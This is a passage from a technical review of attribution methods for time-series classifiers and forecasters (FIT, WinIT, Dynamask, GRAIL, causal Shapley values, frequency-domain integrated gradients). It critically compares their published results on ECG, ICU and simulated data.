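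The same disagreement has a longer history among users of Shapley values. Computing them requires the model's output when only some of the inputs are known. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe two common ways to fill in the rest, interventional and observational. The interventional version draws the missing values without regard to the known ones, and critics object that this tests the model on "impossible data points". The observational version draws values that are likely given the known ones. Its critics object that it can credit an input the model never uses.

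A small calculation shows that both criticisms are correct. Suppose two readings are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9, and a model outputs only the second. If both readings are 1, the interventional scores are 0 for the first reading and 1 for the second. The observational scores are 0.45 and 0.55, because the first reading predicts the output nearly as well as the second.

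Chen and colleagues found the same effect in survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional score was zero, but its observational score was nonzero because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. They point out that a nonzero observational score can help detect bias, since a model may rely on a sensitive characteristic through inputs that correlate with it.

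They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and let each applicant set up to ten of the highest-scoring features to their average values. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much more. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to the average.

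The second experiment aimed to find which genes affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and none to the rest. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking, since it also gave scores to genes that had no weight in the model. Interventional scores improved with a different model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

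Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most uses of explainable AI, which seems right for anyone deciding whether to trust a particular network. But in time series, almost any replacement breaks some correlation, so part of the map will reflect network behaviour that no patient's signal ever triggers. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. Both versions give the same scores when the inputs are independent, but neighbouring points in a signal are usually correlated.

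### Learned replacements: FIT and WinIT

One way to keep altered inputs realistic is to train a second model, a generator, to fill the gaps. FIT (Feature Importance in Time), the method that Tonekaboni and colleagues propose, does this for models that update a prediction as new readings arrive. Suppose a model estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of death every hour from heart rate, blood pressure and other channels. To score the latest heart rate, FIT compares three predictions:

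1. the old prediction, made before any of this hour's readings arrived;
2. the new prediction, made with all of this hour's readings;
3. a partial prediction, made with this hour's real heart rate and generated values for every other channel, averaged over many draws.

The score is the total change minus the part that the heart rate leaves unexplained:

Score = KL(new ‖ old) − KL(new ‖ partial)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the heart rate alone reproduces the new prediction, the second term is zero and the score is at its maximum. If the heart rate makes no difference, the two terms cancel and the score is zero. The score is negative if the heart rate alone would move the prediction further from the new one.

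FIT's generator is a recurrent network, which reads a series step by step. It uses past values to predict a joint normal distribution for the current hour's values, including correlations between channels. The method therefore assumes that, given the past, readings follow a bell curve around a predictable value. A channel that usually stays flat but occasionally jumps would not match this assumption well.

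WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), from Leung and colleagues, deals with effects that arrive late. FIT looks only at the prediction made at the same moment as the reading. WinIT looks at later predictions too, and removes whole stretches of a channel instead of single readings. Let i(a, b) be the change in the prediction at time b when a generator replaces all of a channel's readings from a to b. The score for the reading at time a is then:

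I(a, b) = i(a, b) − i(a + 1, b)

In the fever example, let a be the hour when the temperature jumped. Replacing everything from a onwards removes the whole fever. Replacing everything from a + 1 onwards keeps the first high reading, and the generator may continue the fever from there. The difference between the two results is the score for hour a, which measures what the first high reading contributed. For an hour well before the jump, both replacements remove the fever, so the score is near zero. WinIT averages these scores over a window of later predictions.

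Leung and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data where they knew the right answer. In the spike data, the label changes from 0 to 1 when the first spike appears in one channel. In the delayed version, the label changes two steps after that spike. In the state data, the channel that matters depends on a hidden state, and the right answer is the relevant channel when the state changes. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if a method ranks all the right points above all the others.

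| Method | Spike | Delayed spike | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.022 |
| Replacement with random values from the same channel | 0.944 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.278 |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 |

FIT fails completely when the effect is delayed by two steps, as one would expect from its formula. It also does worse on the simple spike task than random values from the same channel, so a better generator does not necessarily produce a better map. Dynamask gives many points identical scores, so its measured performance depends on how one computes the area. A stricter calculation lowers its result on the state data from 0.278 to 0.038.

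Both teams also used MIMIC-III, a collection of records from about 40,000 intensive-care patients in Boston. They masked the 50 highest-scoring readings for each patient and measured how far the model's AUROC fell. Tonekaboni and colleagues used only patients whose predicted risk changed sharply. When the model predicted death, they report a fall of 0.133 for FIT and 0.095 for the next best method. When it predicted treatments such as ventilation, the fall for FIT was 0.050, smaller than for several simpler methods, the best of which reached 0.072. For predicting death, Leung and colleagues report falls of 0.099 for WinIT, 0.082 for Dynamask and 0.073 for FIT. All these figures depend partly on how the tester fills in the masked readings.

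WinIT's generator makes stronger assumptions than FIT's. It predicts a channel's missing values only from the past, without using the other channels' values at the same time. If blood pressure falls as heart rate rises, WinIT may combine a real fall in pressure with a generated normal heart rate. The generator also treats the values it generates as uncorrelated with one another, apart from what the past predicts, so a long replacement may be more jagged than a real signal.

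Any generator's errors can end up in the attribution map. For f₃, a perfect generator would reconstruct x₁ from x₂ and leave the output unchanged, so x₁ would score zero. If the reconstruction is off by e, the output changes by γδe. The less the training data restrict γ, the more accurate the generator has to be.

### Smooth masks: Dynamask

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, avoid a trained generator by borrowing the replacement from nearby readings. Their method, Dynamask, gives each reading a mask value m between 0 and 1 and replaces the reading x with a blend:

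m × x + (1 − m) × (average of the readings around it)

A mask value m of 1 leaves the reading unchanged, and a value of 0 replaces it with the local average. Another version blurs the signal more strongly as m falls. The mask values are the attribution map. Dynamask starts with an initial mask and repeatedly adjusts it to keep the model's output close to the original, keep only a chosen fraction of the readings, and avoid sudden jumps in m from one time step to the next. The user can then look for the smallest fraction that still reproduces the output.

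In their version of the state data, only one of the three channels matters at each moment, so a third of the readings are relevant. Dynamask marked 32% of readings as important, while integrated gradients marked 87%. The two methods' AUPRC scores were closer, at 0.85 and 0.79. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) reports that mask-based methods now dominate work on explaining time series.

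Dynamask assumes that a local average no longer contains the evidence. This is reasonable for a brief spike, which averaging flattens, but wrong for a sustained shift. If an ST segment stays at 0.2 millivolts for longer than the averaging window, the average in the middle of it is also 0.2. The mask can fall to zero there without changing the output, so the segment gets a low importance score even if the diagnosis depends on it. Widening the window would help, but it would also mix in more of the QRS complex and the T wave.

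The penalty on sudden jumps is another assumption, which Crabbé and van der Schaar describe as a prior belief or a preference of the user. It makes maps easier to read, but it also favors smooth maps, so a smooth map is not evidence that the model uses a smooth stretch of the signal.

### Generated regions: GRAIL

Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, score whole regions that cardiologists have names for, such as the P wave or the QRS complex. This sidesteps the question of how to divide credit between two readings 2 milliseconds apart. GRAIL works in the following steps:

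1. Divide the heartbeat into regions, using experts' annotations or an automatic method.
2. Describe each region by a few numbers, such as its average level and the height of its peak.
3. To remove a region, draw new values for these numbers from a reference group, by default people with normal ECGs, and generate a new waveform that joins up with the signal on either side.
4. Record how the model's output changes as regions go in and out in many different combinations, and average the changes. The result is an Owen value, a Shapley value for inputs that come in groups.

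With the default reference group, a region's score shows how its departure from normal affects the output. The generator is a Gaussian process, which produces random smooth curves that fit given conditions.

To test GRAIL against twelve other methods, Menadjiev and colleagues measured how well each region's score predicted the change in output from removing that region. They ran the test twice, once regenerating the removed region and once replacing it less realistically. A correlation of 1 means the scores ranked the regions perfectly.

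| Data | GRAIL, region regenerated | Best other method, region regenerated | GRAIL, cruder replacement | Best other method, cruder replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial series | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
| Single-lead ECG beats | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |

On the artificial series, which method scores best depends entirely on how the test removes a region. Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching to the test", since a method does best when the test removes regions the same way the method does. They argue that GRAIL's advantage on real ECGs is genuine because it also holds up under the cruder replacement. But they base this on a comparison with only two similar methods, and eight of the twelve methods scored higher than GRAIL.

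The generator is also less realistic than it sounds. Its ranges of plausible values were wrong on every dataset tested, scoring between 0.23 and 0.40 on a scale where 0 means that real readings fall within the ranges as often as they should. In an experiment on the artificial series, replacing the Gaussian process with a more flexible neural network did not help. The correlation under regeneration fell from 0.662 to 0.610, while the correlation under cruder replacement rose from −0.092 to 0.335.

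GRAIL also does little about correlations between regions. It generates each missing region without using the shape of the others, except to join the ends. Menadjiev and colleagues tried a version that takes correlations into account, but the regions' scores did not change. This is because the version uses only correlations within a region, and when a whole region is missing, it has no remaining points to use. A normal QRS complex can therefore end up next to a T wave that would never accompany it. Each piece looks real, but the combination may be impossible, as (0, 1) was for f₃.

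### Causal attributions

Another response is to account for which inputs cause which. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) fills in missing inputs according to what would happen if someone set the known ones to their values. Suppose that the first reading causes the second in the example with a correlation of 0.9. If the model outputs only the second reading, the first gets 0.45, because changing it would change the second and so the output. If the model outputs only the first reading, the second gets nothing, because changing a later reading cannot affect an earlier one, whereas observational Shapley values would give it 0.45.

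If both readings instead have a common cause, changing one would not affect the other, and the causal scores are the same as the interventional ones. This probably describes an ECG better, because the heart produces every reading and one voltage does not cause the next. Someone has to supply the causal structure, and for many signals an accurate structure means the method still uses unrealistic inputs.

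Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2024), in *CausalConceptTS*, ask a different causal question: how would the classifier's output change if one segment looked as it does in a healthy person? To score the T wave of a patient with a heart attack, they generate 40 versions of it with a model trained only on heart attack patients, and 40 with a model trained only on healthy people. Both are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a signal in many small steps. The rest of the ECG stays the same. The score is:

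log₂(average output with the heart attack versions) − log₂(average output with the healthy versions)

A score of 1 means the heart attack versions double the predicted probability. For comparison, the researchers computed an "associational" score, which compares the output for the original ECG with the average output when a generator trained on everyone fills in the segment.

On PTB-XL, the two scores sometimes had opposite signs. For the T wave in lead III, the associational score was negative and the causal score was positive. On weather data, rainfall had the largest positive causal effect on predictions of drought, but its associational score was negative. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff prefer the causal scores because they agree better with published research on heart attacks and droughts. This agreement suggests that the causal scores are plausible, but it does not show which score better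 describes the classifier. The scores also measure different things, so a difference in sign does not necessarily mean that either is wrong.

The method assumes that a disease changes the shape of a segment but not its boundaries. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff acknowledge that this fails for left bundle branch block, which widens the QRS complex. The method also assumes that a generator trained only on healthy people can produce a sensible T wave for the ECG of someone who has had a heart attack. If healthy people and patients were recorded on different machines, the generated T wave could carry that difference too, and the method would then mark the T wave as important when the classifier was responding to the machine. Even a perfect generator would leave a healthy T wave in an otherwise diseased ECG, and Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff concede that this is slightly outside what the classifier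 was built to handle.

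## Patterns that have no single place in time

A model may rely on a pattern that belongs to the whole series, such as a heart rate, a slow upward trend or the pitch of an engine. Researchers call these latent features because they do not appear as values at particular moments. Even a faithful attribution map over time points can show them only indirectly, and realistic replacements for missing readings do not change this.

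### Telling 5 Hz from 7 Hz

Kechris and colleagues built a small network by hand, so that they knew exactly how it worked, to classify recordings by whether they contain a wave that repeats around once a second (1 Hz) or four times a second (4 Hz). For each class, the network has a filter that lets through that class's frequencies and blocks the other's. It then sets negative values to zero and averages the result over time. If a wave has amplitude a and the filter multiplies it by b, the output is ab/π.

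With narrow filters tuned to 5 Hz and 7 Hz, a 5 Hz wave of amplitude 1 gives an output of about 0.32 for its own class and zero for the other. Blanking out any fifth of a second lowers the 5 Hz output by about 2%. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each reading a score proportional to the square of its value. The map of these scores therefore has ten equal bumps a second, one at every crest and trough, and the map for a 7 Hz wave has fourteen, so no moment stands out in either.

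A reader could count the bumps in the map to find the input's frequency, but the count doesn't show whether the model responds to frequency. A model that measures loudness by averaging the squared readings would get a map of exactly the same shape. *FreqLens* (2026) notes, in the context of forecasting, that scores for individual time steps cannot directly identify periodic patterns.

The Fourier transform describes the same recording as a sum of waves, with a coefficient for each frequency. Removing the 5 Hz component reduces the output to zero, while removing any other component changes nothing. A map over frequencies has a single peak, at 5 Hz for one class and at 7 Hz for the other.

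The attribution has a single peak largely because the input is a pure 5 Hz wave. Every other coefficient is zero, and with a zero baseline, a zero coefficient gets no credit, just as a flat stretch of an ECG gets none. The loudness model would get the same single peak. A recording that contains both waves at equal strength separates the two models, because the 5 Hz detector's attribution gives credit only to 5 Hz, while the loudness model's gives half to each wave. The 5 Hz detector's time map becomes less helpful on this recording, since it is nearly blank twice a second, when the two waves cancel, although the 5 Hz wave is present throughout.

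### Experiments with latent features

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) reported in a workshop paper, *Post-Hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, that standard methods fail systematically when the label depends on a latent feature. They tested integrated gradients, KernelSHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network. They knew of no existing method that could highlight latent features in a trained classifier, but *timeXplain* (2020) had already defined explanations based on the frequencies and statistical properties of a series.

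Their longer article, *What about the Latent Space?*, describes ten tasks with simulated series made of sine waves and noise. In four tasks, the label depended on a shapelet, a short distinctive shape that filled a fifth of the series and appeared at the start, in the middle, at the end or in a random place. In the other six, the label depended on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the dominant wave. Each feature had a simple version with one wave and a complex version with ten.

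The table gives the accuracy of four of the six classifiers. An LSTM processes a series step by step, and input-cell attention gives it direct access to earlier readings. CNNs and TCNs are convolutional networks.

| Classifier | Shapelet | Frequency | Phase | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 85.4% | 97.5% | 51.6% | 99.8% |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 93.1% | 93.8% | 95.1% | 100.0% |
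| CNN | 62.2% | 96.1% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| TCN | 74.4% | 96.1% | 98.4% | 99.8% |

A classifier that is right 98% of the time when only the phase differs must have learned something about phase, so a failure to learn doesn't explain an uninformative map. The exception is the plain LSTM, which was barely better than guessing on phase, so its maps for that task are little help in judging the attribution methods.

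The maps were uninterpretable when the label depended on a latent feature. Schröder and colleagues also ran experiments on a real predictive maintenance dataset of vibration recordings from machine bearings, to show that the problem also occurs outside simulations. They call these results a failure of the methods, but an unreadable map may still be faithful. The ten bumps a second on the 5 Hz wave are correct scores, even though they don't show that the label depends on frequency.

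*What about the Latent Space?* recommends trying several types of attribution method. If they highlight one segment, the model probably uses a shapelet. If the maps make no sense, the paper suggests plotting a counterfactual, which is a similar series from the other class, over the original. When the label depended on amplitude or phase, plots with counterfactuals from the Native Guide method showed the difference in the height or position of the peaks.

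For the 5 Hz wave, a counterfactual would show a 7 Hz wave drifting in and out of phase with it, which is easier to understand than a row of bumps. With ten overlapping waves and noise, the difference might be hard to see. The two series can also differ in ways that don't affect the model's output. The article bases its support for counterfactuals on looking at examples, and claims only that counterfactuals might provide more insight.

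The paper also suggests computing the latent features first and training the classifier on those. An attribution map then scores named quantities such as frequencies. But this produces a new model, so it does not help someone who has to judge an existing one.

### How to attribute to something other than time points

An existing model can stay as it is. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, describe a general way to explain it in terms of other features:

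1. Choose a reversible transform T that turns the series x into new coordinates z, such as frequencies.
2. Put the inverse transform in front of the model. The wrapped model, g(z) = f(T⁻¹(z)), turns the coordinates back into a series and passes it to the original model.
3. Apply any attribution method to g, which gives one score for each coordinate.

The wrapped model needs no training, because it produces the same outputs as the original.

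Take a model that measures how fast a patient's temperature is rising. It receives five hourly readings and outputs the slope of the best-fitting straight line:

f = (−2x₁ − x₂ + x₄ + 2x₅) / 10

For readings of 37.0, 37.5, 38.0, 38.5 and 39.0 degrees, the output is 0.5 degrees an hour. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives these scores:

| Coordinates | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Five hourly readings | −7.4, −3.75, 0, 3.85, 7.8 | 0.5 |
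| Average level (38.0) and slope (0.5) | 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |

The time map seems to indicate that the early readings count heavily against the output, the late ones count heavily in favour, and the middle one is irrelevant. The other map gives all the credit to the slope, which is a complete description of what the model does. (A reversible transform needs five coordinates here. The other three describe departures from a straight line, and all are zero for this patient.)

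Both rows add up to 0.5 because completeness holds for both the original and the wrapped model. The scores for g add up to g(z) − g(z′), where z′ is the transformed baseline. The inverse transform turns z back into x and z′ back into the baseline b, so this total equals f(x) − f(b), and changing the coordinates only changes how it is divided.

The Fourier transform needs one more step, because each of its coefficients is a complex number, with a real part p for the cosine wave and an imaginary part q for the sine wave. In cross-domain integrated gradients, Kechris and colleagues treat the two parts as separate inputs and add up their scores. For a zero baseline, the score of frequency k is:

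IGₖ = pₖ × (average of ∂g/∂pₖ) + qₖ × (average of ∂g/∂qₖ)

The averages work as in the ordinary version. Adding the two parts' scores keeps the total correct but hides the phase. If a model distinguishes two 5 Hz waves a quarter of a cycle apart, its frequency map has the same single peak for both classes. Anyone who suspects that a model uses phase should keep the two scores separate.

Vielhaben and colleagues used a similar idea, a "virtual inspection layer", to score the frequencies in heartbeats, and they pointed out that it also works with methods other than layer-wise relevance propagation. Kechris and colleagues show that, for the Fourier transform, their formula is equivalent to adding such a layer to ordinary integrated gradients.

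Besides frequencies, Rezaei and Liu propose a "difference space", whose coordinates are the changes from one reading to the next. A zero then means that nothing changed, which suits an ECG better than a zero voltage does. Their "min-zero space" shifts a series so that its lowest value is zero, which is useful for a kitchen appliance's power consumption because preprocessing has often moved the "off" level away from zero. With DeepLIFT, the shift removed the spurious scores on stretches where an appliance was off.

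More recent methods search for the important coefficients in other ways. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* proposes a learned mask that keeps only a few coefficients of a wavelet or short-time Fourier transform, both of which record how frequencies change over time. *CENDRe* (2026) extracts frequency patterns that a convolutional network uses across many examples, instead of explaining one output at a time.

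### Results for cross-domain integrated gradients

The wrist sensor described earlier is a good test because a pulse appears as a peak at the heart rate and a smaller one at twice that rate. In one recording shown by Kechris and colleagues, the model's estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, and the frequency map highlighted both peaks. In another, the error was 26.78 beats per minute, and the map highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. The frequency map thus distinguished pulse from interference, which the time map could not do.

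They then deleted the highest-scoring features, or kept only those, and measured how much the estimated heart rate changed. The table gives the average change in beats per minute across 15 people. If a ranking is good, the estimate should change a lot when its top features are deleted and only a little when they are the only ones kept.

| Ranking | Delete top 3% | Delete top 25% | Keep only top 3% | Keep only top 25% |
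|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over frequencies | 66.4 | 133.6 | 38.0 | 20.1 |
| Integrated gradients over time points | 10.1 | 50.9 | 94.6 | 57.3 |
| Random frequencies | 8.5 | 37.0 | 123.7 | 100.4 |

The comparison with random frequencies shows that the method picks out frequencies that matter to the model. The comparison with time points is less fair, because deleting one frequency alters every reading in the window. A pulse also has most of its strength in a few frequencies, so 3% of the frequencies can contain far more of the signal than 3% of the readings. The results show that a few frequencies account for the estimate better than a few moments do, but not that the time map was wrong. Ranking the frequencies by amplitude alone would be a useful further comparison.

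Rezaei and Liu face a similar difficulty when they compare spaces. On a dataset of heartbeats, they set the inputs highlighted by integrated gradients to zero, and the predicted class changed for 5% of beats in the time domain and 100% in difference space. But setting one difference to zero shifts every later reading, so the change in difference space alters the heartbeat much more.

To explain a model that detects epileptic seizures from an EEG, Kechris and colleagues used independent component analysis, which tries to separate the mixed signals at the electrodes into statistically independent sources. In their main example, the top-ranked source contained most of the seizure activity, and the sources containing muscle interference received no significant attribution. Deleting the top-ranked source changed the predicted seizure probability by 0.178 on average, compared with 0.008 for deleting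 a random source. Keeping only the top-ranked source changed it by 0.070, compared with 0.440 for keeping only a random one. This comparison is fairer because both rankings use the same kind of feature.

### Two concentrated maps of one model

If a model uses both a brief event and a rhythm, a time map may show only the event and a frequency map only the rhythm. Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, propose a way to detect such cases with an uncertainty principle from signal processing. If a series of N readings has Nₜ non-zero values and its Fourier transform has N_f non-zero coefficients, then:

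Nₜ × N_f ≥ N

A signal cannot be concentrated in both time and frequency. In a series of 500 readings, the number of non-zero readings multiplied by the number of non-zero Fourier coefficients must be at least 500. A single spike has one non-zero reading, so all 500 of its coefficients must be non-zero. A pure wave has two non-zero coefficients, because the transform lists each frequency twice, so at least 250 of its readings must be non-zero.

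Attribution maps rarely contain exact zeros, so Rezaei and colleagues use a version that tolerates small values:

Nₜ × N_f ≥ N × (1 − (εₜ + ε_f))²

Here Nₜ and N_f count only the largest values in a model's time map and frequency map, and εₜ and ε_f measure how much of each map lies outside those values. The test applies the inequality to the two maps as if one were the Fourier transform of the other. If the inequality fails, this is taken to mean that the maps highlight different features and that users should see both.

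Rezaei and colleagues tested this on simulated series that contained a distinctive shapelet, a distinctive frequency or both. With DeepLIFT and the InceptionTime network, the maps for series with both features broke the bound in 78% of cases in one class, but only 8% in the other. The maps also broke it for 42% and 44% of the series with only a shapelet. The researchers attribute this to the network, which responded to a background wave that they had meant to be irrelevant.

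Their forecasting examples include pedestrian counts and hourly temperatures. The time map highlighted the last reading, and the frequency map highlighted one frequency. They infer that the model uses both the last reading and that frequency.

This inference does not hold, because the theorem applies to a signal and its own Fourier transform. The two maps are not such a pair, as Rezaei and colleagues recognise. A broken bound therefore proves only that the frequency map is not the Fourier transform of the time map, which can happen even when a model uses a single feature.

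A forecaster that only repeats the last reading can produce maps that look just like those in the forecasting examples, even though it does not measure any cycle. Given 500 readings of a pure daily cycle that end on a crest with a value of 1, it forecasts 1. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the last reading a score of 1 and all the others zero. The frequency map also has a total of 1, all of it assigned to the daily cycle, because the input contains no other frequency. This gives Nₜ × N_f = 1 × 2 = 2, far below 500.

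The bound breaks because the method multiplies slopes by the input, using readings in one map and Fourier coefficients in the other. A strong daily cycle can therefore dominate the frequency map even if the model gives it no special weight. The plain gradient does not have this problem. By the chain rule, the gradient over frequencies is the Fourier transform of the gradient over time, apart from a sign convention, so the theorem applies. For the forecaster that repeats the last reading, the gradient is a single spike in time and equally large at all 500 frequencies. Because the theorem applies, the plain gradient never broke the bound in the experiments, a result that Rezaei and colleagues tentatively attribute to its lack of a baseline.

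The attribution method can also cause a violation by itself. LIME broke the bound for most series because it selects only a few features, whatever the model does. In one example, combining 100 runs of LIME removed the violation. Violations also depend on the network. On stock prices, integrated gradients broke the bound for every sample with one network and for none with another.

An experiment can distinguish a model that uses the daily cycle from one that repeats the last reading. Adding a second wave at the daily frequency that crosses zero at the last reading strengthens the cycle without changing that reading, so the forecast will not move if the model only repeats it. Showing both maps is still sensible, because a time map alone would not help explain the 5 Hz detector and a frequency map alone would mislead readers about this forecaster. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that the result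 is inconclusive if the bound holds.

### Clean maps in the wrong domain

Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice of domain can produce maps that look clean but mislead. Their forecasting example shows how this could happen. They split an artificial series into a rising trend and a repeating seasonal pattern, then attributed a TimesFM forecast to the two components. For a forecast one step ahead, they attributed 7.5 units to the trend and −1.96 to the seasonal pattern, both close to the true values.

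This looks like evidence that TimesFM tracks the trend and the season separately, but repeating the last reading could also explain it if the series changes little between readings. A model that did this would give each component its value at that reading, which would be close to the true value one step later. Repetition is a poorer explanation of their longer forecast, because the season would have changed by then, yet the seasonal credit was only 5.1% off. The trend's credit was 21% off, and they conclude that the model underweights the trend.

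One reason for caution with any such split is that each reading is the sum of its trend and its season, so the model's output has the same slope with respect to both, and the plain gradient cannot distinguish them. Integrated gradients distinguishes them only by multiplying that slope by each component's height. Rezaei and Liu noticed this problem and adjusted the scores by removing each component in turn and measuring the drop in the model's confidence.

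Kechris and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that choosing a domain is part of deciding what to ask. Someone who wants to know whether a heart-rate estimate comes from the pulse has good reason to choose the frequency domain. The group's results on recordings of spoken digits support the idea that no domain is best for everything. The most faithful map for recognising the digit used the cepstrum, a transform common in speech analysis, while the most faithful map for recognising the speaker's gender used time and frequency together.

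This is a fair reply, since a map over time points also depends on a choice of coordinates, and that choice is often a bad one. But it relies heavily on the user's knowledge. An engineer who wrongly believes that a machine fault has a characteristic frequency can get a frequency map with a sharp peak, and the map won't reveal the mistake. Rezaei and Liu suggest choosing the space with the sparsest map, which could make this problem worse by favouring whichever map looks cleanest. They add, however, that someone familiar with the data must judge whether a space is suitable.

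The user can at least test the map by using it to predict how the model will respond to a changed signal. If a frequency map indicates that a model estimates the pulse from a peak at 70 beats per minute, moving that peak to 80 and its harmonic to match, while leaving the interference alone, should raise the estimate by about 10.

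## Comparing methods, retrained models and randomised models

There are three ways to check an attribution map without altering the signal or knowing the right answer. The first is to explain the same prediction with several methods and compare the maps. The second is to compare maps from several networks that differ only in their random starting weights. The third is to replace a network's learned weights with random ones and see whether the map changes. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, ran all three checks on ECG networks, along with a test that altered the highlighted points.

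One study used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at a hospital in Utrecht. It covered nine diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that starts in the atria), first-degree AV block and both bundle branch blocks. The study trained 90 networks, ten for each diagnosis, from different random starts. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. It then applied 12 attribution methods and produced more than 1.5 million maps.

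Each input was a median beat, a single heartbeat that the ECG machine computes by lining up all the beats in ten seconds of recording. Using median beats makes maps easy to compare, but it discards the spacing between beats, which defines a slow or fast rhythm. The networks for diagnosing slow and fast rhythms therefore had to rely on indirect signs, and there may be several of these.

### Several methods, one prediction

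Arends and colleagues measured how similar two maps were by their correlation, which is 1 if the maps have the same shape and 0 if they are unrelated. They first smoothed each map over about 62 milliseconds, so the correlations between the raw maps are probably even lower.

| Methods compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and other methods that use a baseline | 0.34 to 0.96 |
| Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM | 0.37 |
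| Other pairs of activation-based methods, such as Grad-CAM | below 0.10 |
| Methods from different families | uniformly low |

Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Saliency, the plain gradient, agreed well with SmoothGrad. Gradient times input did not correlate with either, but moderately resembled the methods that use a baseline.

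Low agreement between methods is common outside medicine too. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

These figures do not show that any of the maps is wrong. The three maps of the three-point model at the start are all correct, but their pairwise correlations are only 0.43, −0.40 and 0.65, because each was computed to answer a different question. Sarpong and Commey state the general principle that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a way of representing missing inputs, a path and a set of perturbations.

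Agreement between methods can be just as uninformative. The highest correlation, 0.96, was between GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of integrated gradients. Both average the gradient over noisy inputs and multiply it by the distance from a baseline. Because the two calculations are nearly the same, any bias towards tall peaks would appear in both maps.

Comparing methods is more useful if the user keeps the output and the baseline fixed. Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values then give the same scores on a linear model, so a large difference between them indicates that the model's response is not linear, perhaps because it combines several time points. That is a reason not to read the scores as separate contributions, but it doesn't help the user choose between the maps.

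### Several networks, one method

Arends and colleagues next compared maps of the same ECG from networks with different random starts. They call the average correlation self-consistency. It was between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods, with SmoothGrad highest at 0.82 and Guided Grad-CAM lowest at 0.29. Grad-CAM was the most erratic, with a standard deviation of 0.39. The diagnosis made less difference than the method: averages over all methods ran from 0.54 for low QRS voltage and for an enlarged left ventricle to 0.62 for first-degree AV block. (The paper also gives an overall average of 0.52, which does not fit those figures.)

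They regard this as a weakness of the methods, citing the principle that functionally equivalent models should get similar attributions. But that principle applies to models that give the same output for every possible input, and two networks with similar AUROCs can be far from equivalent. If two neighbouring readings are always equal and each network uses a different one, the networks' correct gradient maps have a correlation of −1. Arends and colleagues accept that different starts can lead to different but equally valid solutions.

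An experiment on online courses suggests that differences between networks can matter more than noise in the explanation method. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes five recurrent networks per course, trained from different random starts, with no detectable difference in performance. The importance scores varied widely from network to network. When the researchers kept one network and reran the explanation method with new random numbers, the scores varied much less. (The method searched for small changes that would alter a prediction, so it was not one of those that Arends and colleagues tested.)

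*Agree to Disagree* (2021) measures how consistent explanations are across retrained versions of a network. It scores how distinct two versions' explanations of the same inputs are, from 0 to 1, averages the scores over all pairs of versions, and subtracts the average from 1.

Changing the type of model can affect explanations more than changing the random start. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared Shapley values across 24 tabular datasets, using only cases where two models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5. Pairs of tree-based models agreed much better than a tree-based model and a linear one. Thackshanaramana argues mainly that a linear model cannot represent an interaction, such as education mattering more for people with long experience, so it must spread the credit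 differently. However, the predictions were matched only on their yes-or-no answer, and two models can give the same answer with different probabilities, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Image models show the same pattern. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) examined models that predict people's judgements of whether images are authentic. Some network designs gave consistent attribution maps when retrained, but different designs gave different maps for the same image. The study concludes that explanations from any single model are less useful unless researchers evaluate several models in parallel.

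Retraining a network can change its attribution map, and how much this matters depends on what the map is for. An engineer who has to approve one installed network wants to know what that network uses, so the map is not undermined if a retrained network would use something else. The difference matters more to a cardiologist who hopes to learn where a disease shows up in the ECG. If the map highlights the T wave in one network and the P wave in the next, neither map is good evidence about the disease. Training ten networks and considering only the features that recur in their maps would be safer, although a shortcut in the training data could recur in all ten.

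Low self-consistency could therefore mean either that the networks differ and the maps reflect this, or that the maps are noisy. The correlation alone cannot distinguish between the two. One way to do so would be to test each network's map on both networks. If altering the points highlighted for network A affects A more than it affects B, and the reverse holds for B's map, the maps have captured a real difference.

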